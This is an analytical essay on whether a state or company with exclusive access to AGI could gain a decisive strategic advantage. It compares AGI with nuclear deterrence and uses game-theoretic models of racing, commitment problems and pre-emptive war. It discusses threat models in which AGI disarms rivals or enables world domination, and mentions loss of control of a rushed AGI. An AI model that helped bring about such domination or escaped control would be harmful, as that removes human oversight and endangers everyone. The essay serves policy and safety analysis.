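# Exclusive access to AGI: first-mover advantage, cooperation and the comparison with nuclear deterrence

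## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking work at least as well as people. Several American companies and their Chinese competitors are trying to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a large part of the programming at the companies that build AI.

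That matters because AI research is thinking work too. If AI systems did the research that produces better AI, each generation could speed up the development of the next, and capability might rise very fast. Writers call this an intelligence explosion or, in older texts, the "singularity". Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in what coding agents already do.

A developer or government has exclusive access to an AI system when it can use the system and no rival has an equivalent. The claim is that a party with exclusive access to an AGI able to set off an intelligence explosion would get so far ahead that it would have no reason to share the system or keep its promises. Rivals would foresee this and refuse to cooperate long before it happened. Shulman and Armstrong set out most of this argument in 2011. People who make it today often add a contrast with nuclear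 weapons, which two hostile states can both own for decades without using. The commentator Hunter Ash has written of AGI, "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Ash and disagrees.

### The argument step by step

1. One party gets exclusive access to AGI. A company might keep its strongest system for its own use, or a government might build one in secret. The nearest evidence is how AI companies treat their most capable models now, and how soon competitors catch up.

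2. The lead grows instead of closing. A follower can often copy or spy its way back into contention, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. An intelligence explosion would work the other way. The leader's systems would improve faster than anyone else's, so a rival a few months behind on the calendar could be many generations behind in technology. The short American nuclear monopoly is the obvious historical test.

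3. The lead becomes decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term is decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Against a nuclear-armed rival, this turns on whether AGI could disarm it, a question that military analysts have begun to study.

4. The holder then needs nothing from others, and nobody can punish it. Its AI systems would have to replace foreign suppliers, customers and allies. Arguments about what a sole holder would still want from other people bear on this step, since others can bargain with a holder that wants something.

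5. So the holder has no self-interested reason to share the system or to keep agreements. It might still share out of generosity or principle. American conduct between 1945 and 1949 is some guide to how a holder behaves, and so is the conduct of AI companies with models that nobody else has.

6. Rivals foresee all this, and cooperation fails before AGI exists. They race, sabotage the leader or attack first. Formal models of the race bear on this step, as do proposals to deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage, and experiments in which people play simulated races.

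The claim depends most on the ideas that the lead would grow and that it would be decisive, and these are also the most disputed. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that a brilliant design still has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything. Others think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If it is right, the espionage objection is more damaging, because slow production would only delay a leader whose secrets were safe, whereas good spies would keep the rival close behind.

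The collapse of cooperation depends on what rivals believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues observe that even an unjustified fear of a disarming attack might make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also allow for the opposite mistake, in which officials dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI) as science fiction and so see no reason to attack anyone over it. Even a proof that AGI could never confer world domination would therefore prevent a race only if governments believed it.

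The first-mover advantage is the extra benefit of obtaining AGI first rather than second. It can be large even if coming second is still worth something. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) list influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage among its possible sources. In their model, the country that comes second still gains something because it can adopt the technology once it exists. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the second mover's payoff at approximately zero, which comes close to assuming a decisive strategic advantage from the start.

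A decisive strategic advantage is hard to get. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy, since the United States and Russia can each devastate the planet with nuclear weapons but cannot rule it.

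### Two hunters and two games

Whether rivals cooperate depends on what each stands to gain and on what each expects the other to do. Game theory is the study of such choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces it with two hunters who have set out after a stag and lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which succeeds only if both do, or give up and catch a hare alone. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Here a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare 1 and catching nothing 0.

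Changing one payoff turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This happens if a hunter who deserts a faithful partner can also take the partner's supplies, for a total payoff of 3.

| What the hunters do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the plan | 2 each | 2 each |
| One deserts | 1 for the deserter, 0 for the partner | 3 for the deserter, 0 for the partner |
| Both desert | 1 each | 1 each |

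A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The stag hunt has two, one in which both players keep to the plan and one in which both desert. If the partner keeps to the plan, a player gets 2 by keeping to it and 1 by deserting; if the partner deserts, the player gets 0 by keeping to the plan and 1 by deserting. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because the players lose only by failing to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by deserting whatever the partner does, 3 rather than 2 if the partner keeps to the plan and 1 rather than 0 if the partner deserts. The only equilibrium is for both to desert and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if they both kept to the plan.

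The difference between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma matters a great deal to anyone drafting a treaty. Stag hunters who can talk to and check on each other have good reason to keep cooperating. Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains most by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds that players need to know only their own payoffs to conclude that they should defect. Cooperation then requires changing the payoffs, for example by penalizing defection.

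Repeated play can supply the penalty, because a player who deserts in one round may suffer for it in a later one. But Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, so there is no later round in which others could punish the winner. They find that the race to AGI can be either game, depending on how the reward for coming first compares with the danger that hurried development creates for everyone.

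### First strike, second strike and mutual assured destruction

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing such an attack. When both sides have it, an attacker would be destroyed in return. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Owning nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's remark that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He argued that even if the defender scattered the bombers over ten sites and sheltered them well, the chance of one surviving the attack would be on the order of one in a million.

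Survival was only one of Wohlstetter's six requirements for a retaliating force. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. An attacker can prevent effective retaliation by making any one of the six impossible, and some scholars of deterrence worry that AI could help an attacker do this. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that AI-based intelligence work could make missiles and submarines much easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could disable command and control.

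*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes mutual assured destruction (MAD) as a stag hunt and gives illustrative payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. If one side attacks alone, the victim gets −5 and retaliates, which leaves the attacker with −2. If both attack, each gets −4. A side does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but it does better to attack if it expects an attack, since it may destroy some of the weapons that would be used against it. On this account, nuclear peace depends both on each side's confidence that the other will hold back and on the fear of retaliation, without which a lone attacker would not suffer a loss.

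### Two meanings of "no second strike"

The claim that the loser of an AGI race would have no second strike can mean two things. It can mean that the loser would have no AGI to respond with. Ash argues that this would happen to a country that kept to a ban, because it could not suddenly build its own AGI once a rival had switched one on. The claim can also mean that the loser would be unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons either, for example because the winner's AGI had found its submarines or cut its chain of command.

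A country without AGI would not necessarily lose its nuclear deterrent. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment and that missiles can run on 1950s technology. The United States also divides its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Goldstein and Salib do not rule out that AGI could defeat such a deterrent, but they think this is far from obvious.

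Goldstein and Salib argue that if AGI could not overcome nuclear deterrence, a United States that had lost the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the rest of the world. It could credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A rival with AGI might expect to win proxy wars there and elsewhere. This would be a heavy defeat for the United States, but the winner would not dominate the world, because the threat of nuclear war would still deter it from some actions.

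Nuclear threats probably can't stop a country from breaking a promise to share AGI, because few leaders would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over software that another country was keeping to itself. So even if nuclear deterrence still works, a weaker form of the claim holds. The country with AGI cannot rule its rivals, but it can get away with refusing to share, unless they have a milder way to punish refusal.

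Tan goes further in a policy essay for the Lowy Institute, arguing that the logic of mutually assured destruction (MAD) "dissolves" under the first-mover advantage of AGI. For a nuclear-armed country that loses the race to AGI, this follows only if the winner can also disarm it. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so without AGI they would have nothing to strike back with unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

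### Companies and governments as holders

A company with exclusive access to AGI is in a weaker position than a state, because it is subject to a government. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that American governments may take almost any private property, including company shares, if they pay just compensation. In Porcaro's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, and the government takes control by taking all of them and paying $200 million. Porcaro is writing about Anthropic, an AI developer that in November 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

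The US government had already pressured Anthropic in other ways over its refusal to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026). Officials also threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

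By the end of that week, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the first threat and carried out the second. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on March 26. On April 8 an appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still applying the designation on September 3, despite a judge's ruling against it.

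None of this gave the government control of the company's models, and Rozenshtein thinks the Defense Production Act is ambiguous enough to support either side. But the government could still punish the company for refusing, and the company had to rely on the courts, whose rulings protect it only if the government obeys them.

A company would therefore have to get beyond its own government's reach before it could be safe from punishment by anyone. Shulman and Armstrong expect states to have strong incentives to control any system capable of an intelligence explosion. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries decide and firms follow. If a government did step in, exclusive access would pass from the company to the state, and the same argument would apply to a more powerful holder. The exception is a company whose AI improves so quickly or quietly that officials find out too late to intervene.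 A state has no government above it, so only other states can restrain it from outside, and a few of those have nuclear weapons.

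## Why a sole holder might refuse to share, and why it might not

A state with exclusive access to AGI could ignore other states only if its lead were big enough to protect it from them. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a head start of a few months might be enough, because a lot of research could happen in that time. They imagine a government that runs an AI version of the Manhattan Project, gets sole access to advanced systems for a few months or years, and uses them to start an intelligence explosion. Its rivals would be many generations behind until their own explosions began.

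### How months can turn into years

Suppose a country gets AGI six months before its rival, and AGI makes research ten times faster. In those six months, the leader does research that would have taken five years at the old pace. The rival gets to where the leader was at the start of that period, so the leader is now five years ahead. If AGI only doubles the speed of research, the leader is one year ahead.

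If the rival gets AGI too and both sides then work at ten times the old speed, the leader stays five years ahead as long as neither copies the other.

Shulman and Armstrong care about the size of the gap because a small edge changes little between nuclear powers. A country with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. They think a gap of many generations is much more likely to let the leader safely disarm such a rival than any one generation is to defeat the one just before it. It isn't obvious that five years amounts to many generations, and the arithmetic also leaves out production. Five years might be many generations in software, but armed forces keep aircraft and submarines in service for decades.

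Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, explains why the gap might keep growing. He writes the speed at which an AI system improves as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to supply more than everyone else combined. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster still.

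In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system's capacity doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capacity reaches a thousand times the crossover level in just under 18 months. If a rival followed the same path six months behind, its system would have about four-fifths of the leader's capacity when the leader reached the crossover. By the time the leader's system had grown a thousandfold, the rival's would be at less than four times the crossover level, putting the leader ahead by a factor of about 260. Growth can't follow this formula for long, since it makes capacity infinite 18 months after the crossover, but the example illustrates how a modest lead could become enormous even if the rival made no mistakes.

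In a second example from Bostrom, a project takes a year to get from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. A project with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. Their intelligence explosions would overlap, but only the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

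Head starts of that length have been common. Bostrom finds that, for six technologies the superpowers raced to develop, the gap between first and second place ranged from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. In many of these races, the country that was behind learned from spies and published information, so the gaps reflect some copying. An intelligence explosion that took days or weeks would be shorter than any of these gaps, while one that took decades would leave time for several projects to go through it together.

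Copying normally helps followers, but Bostrom thinks it may help them less once they are far behind, because they may no longer understand what the leader is doing or may lack the equipment to use it. He adds that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. But an AI system is software, so a country whose spies copied an AGI would not have to build it, as it would with stolen plans for an atomic bomb. It would only need enough computers to run the copy.

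### Hoarding or trading

Many people expect a slower intelligence explosion that spreads as industrial technology did, through trade and imitation. They think one project could pull away only by producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this doesn't follow from a slower explosion. Kokotajlo accepts AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, yet he puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

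Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history ran ten times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage that a thirty-year lead once did, and if it ran a hundred times faster, about four months would be enough.

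Readers of the post disputed the thirty-year figure. One replied that if the Germany of 1939 had found itself in 1910, its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 could not have supplied them. The same reader said that the United States had roughly a thirty-year advantage in equipment in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Another objected that the figure came from the largest countries, while an AI project that spends a billion dollars a year makes up about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. This reader thought most of the puzzle was how such a project would grow big enough to threaten anyone. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had also started with a tiny force.

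Even if a thirty-year lead is the right standard, it would be hard to meet. A holder that had AGI to itself for six months and did research at ten times the normal speed would gain a lead of five years. To gain thirty years in that time, it would have to do research at sixty times the normal speed.

Kokotajlo argues that a project can get ahead because everyone can use published innovations, but only their owner can use secret ones. Suppose ten rivals each make nine innovations a year and publish five, while the leader makes ten and publishes five. The public pool grows by 55 a year. Each rival can use those and its own four secrets, 59 in all, while the leader can use 60. Together the rivals make nine times as many innovations as the leader, yet each falls one further behind it every year. If having more innovations also makes a project faster, the gap grows faster.

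This works only if the leader can keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, which depend on people and institutions that would change slowly. He also thought a project could run for years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He noted that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time.

Christiano objected that a project that hoarded its technology would fall behind. Companies let others use their technology in return for payments that fund more research, and a project that refused to trade would have less to spend on computing power than the projects that did. Kokotajlo replied that this was true only in the long run. But he later saw that in an economy growing that fast, a backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. He suggested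 that a government could get around this by taxing the booming AI industry and spending the money on its own secret project.

Another reader pointed out that a project can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The income makes hoarding easier to afford. It also weakens trade as an argument for sharing, because customers give a holder a reason to keep its commercial promises but not to let anyone else have the AGI.

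Kokotajlo later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake. He still thought that a gradual explosion could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, but he had come to believe in "a strong automatic force" that makes this less likely the more widely the explosion is spread. The trouble is that the followers speed up too. The original post describes a leader whose head start shrinks to six months and is then worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress. (The post's own multipliers give 5 to 50.) But a head start is a stock of discoveries that the followers haven't made yet, and if their research becomes ten times faster, they get through that stock ten times sooner. Here is what happens to a six-month lead when research speeds up tenfold:

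| Who gets the speed-up | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level | Lead, in research at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Each project only when it builds its own AGI | 6 months | 5 years |
| Everyone at once | About 18 days | 6 months |

Shulman and Armstrong's argument still holds after this correction because they assume that only the leader gets the speed-up. A holder therefore has a reason to be careful about what it sells. If its customers can use the AGI for AI research, they get the speed-up too, and the lead stops growing. A holder that wanted both income and a growing lead would sell services such as medical advice and accounting, and keep AI research for itself.

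### Why rivals might not believe a promise to share

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever controls it, and the leader promises a rival 40 of that in exchange for being left alone. If the rival attacks the leader's data centres instead, each side ends up with 25. Both would prefer the deal, which gives the leader 60 and the rival 40. But once the leader has AGI it can keep all 100, and if nobody can punish it, it has no selfish reason to share. The rival foresees this and attacks, because 25 is better than 0. The promise would be credible only if the rival could later make the leader lose more than 40 for breaking it.

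This is a commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the usual version, in which one state is growing stronger than another. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know that the rising state will later prefer to break the promise.

Political scientists take much of their account of such problems from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which he imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later. Two countries with second-strike capability are in a better position, because each could still retaliate after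 being attacked.

Fearon also works out when an advantage to the attacker makes peace impossible. Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. Let p_f be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, p_s its chance if B does, and c_A and c_B the costs of war to each side. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p_f − c_A. B will keep the peace only if A's share is at most p_s + c_B. No division satisfies both when

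p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Suppose that in a war each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake, whoever wins. If attacking first raises A's chance of winning from 45% to 55%, any division that gives A between 45% and 55% will hold. If it raises A's chance from 20% to 80%, A wants at least 70% and B will concede at most 30%. Both would still be better off dividing the stakes peacefully than fighting, but neither could trust the other to respect the division. An AGI that could disarm a rival would push p_f towards 1 and p_s towards 0, and if it could do so with little loss, it would make war less damaging as well.

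Fearon distinguishes situations that reward attacking first from preventive war and from disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in all three. AGI could fit any of them, because it might reward whoever attacks first, make one side stronger over time, and be the thing the two sides are bargaining over. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a state on the verge of superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of pre-emptive war.

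A treaty wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If a country breaks a nuclear arms agreement, the others can punish it afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any sanctions by the time they came. The others would therefore need to catch it beforehand, which is hard because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialized equipment. Shulman and Armstrong think inspectors would have to monitor both the people and the computers throughout every member country.

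Shulman and Armstrong also argue that states have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because an intelligence explosion anywhere would expose every country to accidents and domination. A new nuclear power is a limited threat, since deterrence works and the existing powers protect their allies. They leave open whether this extra motive outweighs the extra difficulty of enforcing an AI treaty, and so whether such a treaty is more likely.

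Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) argue in *Beyond MAD?* that nuclear deterrence through mutual assured destruction (MAD) would not be enough to prevent catastrophe between states with AGI, even if people stayed in control of the systems. A belligerent state could use its AGI to work out how to wreck a rival's economy, or could spread code that disabled power grids and communications. It would also gain an advantage in negotiations long before any fighting. If it were the only state with AGI, its advantage would be "potentially incalculable".

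Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy offer scenarios rather than evidence, and none of the scenarios requires the AGI to destroy the rival's missiles. Their argument is strongest for harm that a government would not start a nuclear war over or could not trace to anyone. It is weaker for an attack that left a nuclear-armed country without electricity, since a government facing collapse might well retaliate. They also accept that a state might try to improve cooperation between countries by using a system that only gives advice, but they don't think it prudent to count on this while nationalism is rising.

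Rivals can also distrust a sincere offer to share. Bostrom recounts that at the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan proposed to share the technology of his planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev took the offer for a trick, noting that the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. Reagan may have meant it, but Gorbachev had no way to hold him or a later president to it.

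*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers whether AI developers could make a promise to share more believable by publishing their methods and code early. If openness became a firm habit, or if developers made commitments they couldn't easily back out of, competitors could expect a share of the benefits even if they lost the race, and would have less reason to rush. But a developer could stay open while the stakes were low and stop publishing just before AGI, so Bostrom concludes that openness a developer can reverse is not a credible commitment to share.

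Bostrom also suggests that competitors hold stock in each other or run joint research ventures, so that each gains if another succeeds. A stake is more reliable than a promise because the rival owns it before the race ends. Courts can enforce such stakes between companies, but a government that holds AGI could tell its courts to ignore foreign shareholders.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose avoiding the question of sharing by having countries build the world's first and only AGI together under a special United Nations agency, with the International Space Station as a precedent. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that partners joined the space station largely to split the cost, and that a project with enormous consequences for security would be harder to arrange. A country might stay out because it thought it could win alone, or because it feared that other members would use what they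 learned in a secret project at home.

### What a holder would still want from other people

At first, a sole holder of AGI would depend heavily on others, which would give it a reason to treat them well. An American project, for example, would run on chips made largely in Taiwan and would buy its electricity. Bostrom expects that in the short term a project would get more computing power by buying or renting it, and that new chip factories would normally take years to build, though superintelligence might shorten this radically. Suppliers could bargain with the holder throughout an intelligence explosion that depended on new hardware, but if better software were enough, the explosion might be over before they had any reason to cut the holder off.

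Trade could continue after a fast intelligence explosion, because better software doesn't create more land or copper ore. But a holder with a large enough lead to disarm everyone could also take what it wanted, so gains from trade protect other countries only as long as trading is easier for the holder than taking.

The holder also needs allies less as its lead grows. While it still needs them, it has reason to share with a few trusted partners rather than with everyone. In the Second World War, Britain told the United States that it had broken the German Enigma code but hid this from the Soviet Union, although both were its allies. An AGI holder might share just as selectively, which would reassure its friends somewhat but not the rivals most likely to attack it.

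A holder who expects the technology to leak has a different reason to share, because it can trade access for something while access is still valuable. Kokotajlo notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks an AI project would leak less than a whole economy. A fast explosion also leaves little time for theft. A spy who copied the AGI in its first week might let his country keep up, but one who took two years to get in would be far too late.

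Fear of attack matters most before the lead becomes decisive. Bostrom warns that a project losing a winner-takes-all race might launch a desperate strike, and that the leader, expecting this, might strike first. Sharing could reassure the losing project. If the intelligence explosion were slow, the leader might be vulnerable for years and have a strong reason to keep reassuring its rivals. If it were fast, the danger would come mainly beforehand, from rivals who saw it coming. The leader would then have a strong reason to make promises early, but no selfish reason to keep them once it was safe.

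Law restrains a holder only if officials have time to act and the power to enforce their decisions, but a holder can follow moral principles even if officials have neither. Bostrom argues that, in fairness, everyone should get a share of the benefits of superintelligence, because a project that builds it puts everyone on Earth in danger, including people who never agreed to it. A holder that accepted this argument would have the same reason to share whether the intelligence explosion was fast or slow.

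A sole holder might also lose very little by sharing. Bostrom observes that if the universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one galaxy for every living person. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Before the race, this preference gives everyone a selfish reason to agree on how to divide the galaxies. Afterwards the winner is no longer gambling, but if it has more than it can use, it loses little by giving some away.

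Bostrom points out that some people care about being richer than others, so no amount of wealth would satisfy all of them. He adds that advanced technology might let people turn wealth into things that money can't buy now, such as a vastly longer life, in which case even a very rich holder might want more. Even a holder who gave everyone wealth and medicine could still keep the AGI, along with the power to stop giving.

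The holder's own members might also restrain it. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each member therefore has some reason to uphold the rules that protect everyone. This holds however fast the intelligence explosion is, but only while the group still needs its members. If AI systems did all the work, a leader could ignore or dismiss colleagues who objected. Bostrom adds that a single AI system acting for itself would not have this problem.

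A large lead makes both generosity and domination easier. Bostrom asks what a country would do if it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost no damage done. That would remove much of what might hold a government back from a first strike, such as the deaths, the expense and the uncertainty. He thinks this makes a power with superintelligence more likely to use its advantage to set up a single authority over the world. He doesn't assume this would be a tyranny, since it could be a fair and representative world government.

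A holder might even refuse to share because it cared about other people. In his paper on openness, Bostrom supposes that making an AGI safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. A project with a long enough lead could stop to do that work, but if it had shared everything, a less careful competitor could overtake it in the meantime. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a power with a decisive advantage could use it to enforce safety rules on everyone and slow later development, and Kokotajlo thinks such a project might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a holder with these intentions from one that meant to keep everything for itself.

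## Models of the choice to race or hold back

A government that can't count on a rival to share AGI has to decide how fast to build its own. Hurrying improves its chance of coming first but leaves less time to make the system safe. Abraham and colleagues reduce this decision to a game that fits in a small table. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Neither knows what the other has chosen, and exactly one of them then develops AGI. Their payoffs depend on four quantities:

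- A is what AGI is worth to the country that gets it first.
- B is what it is worth to the other country, which can adopt AGI once it exists.
- x is the chance that a country that holds back will still come first if its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the expected cost of the extra danger, such as losing control of the AGI, its use to make weapons of mass destruction, or war between great powers. Both countries pay c if either accelerates.

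Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The gain from accelerating is therefore

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Accelerating is the better choice if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing, is larger than c.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country bears c whether or not it accelerates, so c doesn't affect the comparison, and accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is positive as long as winning is better than losing.

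If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is more than c, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. Mutual restraint and a race are then both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

Say that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, and that a country holding back against an accelerating rival has a 30% chance of winning. The threshold for c is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Here are the payoffs when c is 10, with country 1's payoff first:

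| c = 10 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Each country gains 6 by accelerating while the other holds back, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. If c is 30, the same temptation costs a country 14:

| c = 30 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
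| Country 1 accelerates | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

### How much trust restraint needs

With c at 30, both countries want to hold back together, but each is afraid of doing it alone. A country that holds back comes out 14 ahead if its rival does the same and 16 behind if its rival accelerates. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to do so (16/30). In general, the probability it needs is the threshold, 16, divided by c, which is 80% when c is 20 and 10% when c is 160.

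Inspections could raise a government's confidence above that level, though they would achieve nothing by themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation needs reliable ways for the United States and China to verify each other's conduct.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of the kind in the second table. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy, which would make c large. But a decisive military advantage also makes A − B large, which strengthens the temptation to race. Their conclusion follows only if the danger grows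 more than the temptation does.

Some heads of AI companies have talked as if they were in a trust dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. An executive who saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and cared only about his own company's payoff, would have said no. However, executives risk little by saying yes in public when nobody expects the condition to be met.

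### Who pays for a catastrophe

Raising c makes restraint possible, but in this model it can never stop a race that both sides expect. Even if c were 1,000, a country facing an accelerating rival would get −940 by accelerating and −956 by holding back. Companies can end up in a similar position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely.

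The grim result for c = 1,000 depends on the assumption in the RAND payoffs that both countries lose c if either accelerates, even when the careful country gets AGI first. That seems right if the danger is a war brought on by the race itself, but it seems wrong if the danger is losing control of a hastily built AGI, because a careful winner would have prevented that.

Suppose instead that a catastrophe happens only if the country that wins has accelerated. With the same A, B and x, a country that held back against an accelerating rival would avoid the catastrophe 30% of the time. If c were above about 53, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so the race would stop even if the countries didn't trust each other at all.

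Abraham and colleagues also assume that two countries accelerating is no more dangerous than one, though they say a later model might change this. Dropping the assumption can change a country's best choice. Suppose c is 10 if one country accelerates and 30 if both do. A country whose rival holds back still prefers to accelerate, for a payoff of 66 instead of 60. But a country whose rival accelerates prefers to hold back, for 34 instead of 30. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't slow down.

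### What the loser has to fear

Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but someone who expects the winner to dominate the world would not accept that. If losing means subjugation, B might be −100, as bad as winning is good. That would make the gap between winning and losing 200 and raise the threshold for c from 16 to 40.

With c at 30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Each country can expect 0 if both hold back and −30 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it can expect 10 and its rival can expect −70. Only the loser's outcome has changed from the second table, while the danger of catastrophe, the value of winning and the odds are the same. The switch happens when B falls below −50, so leaving the loser somewhat worse off than before AGI would not be enough to cause it.

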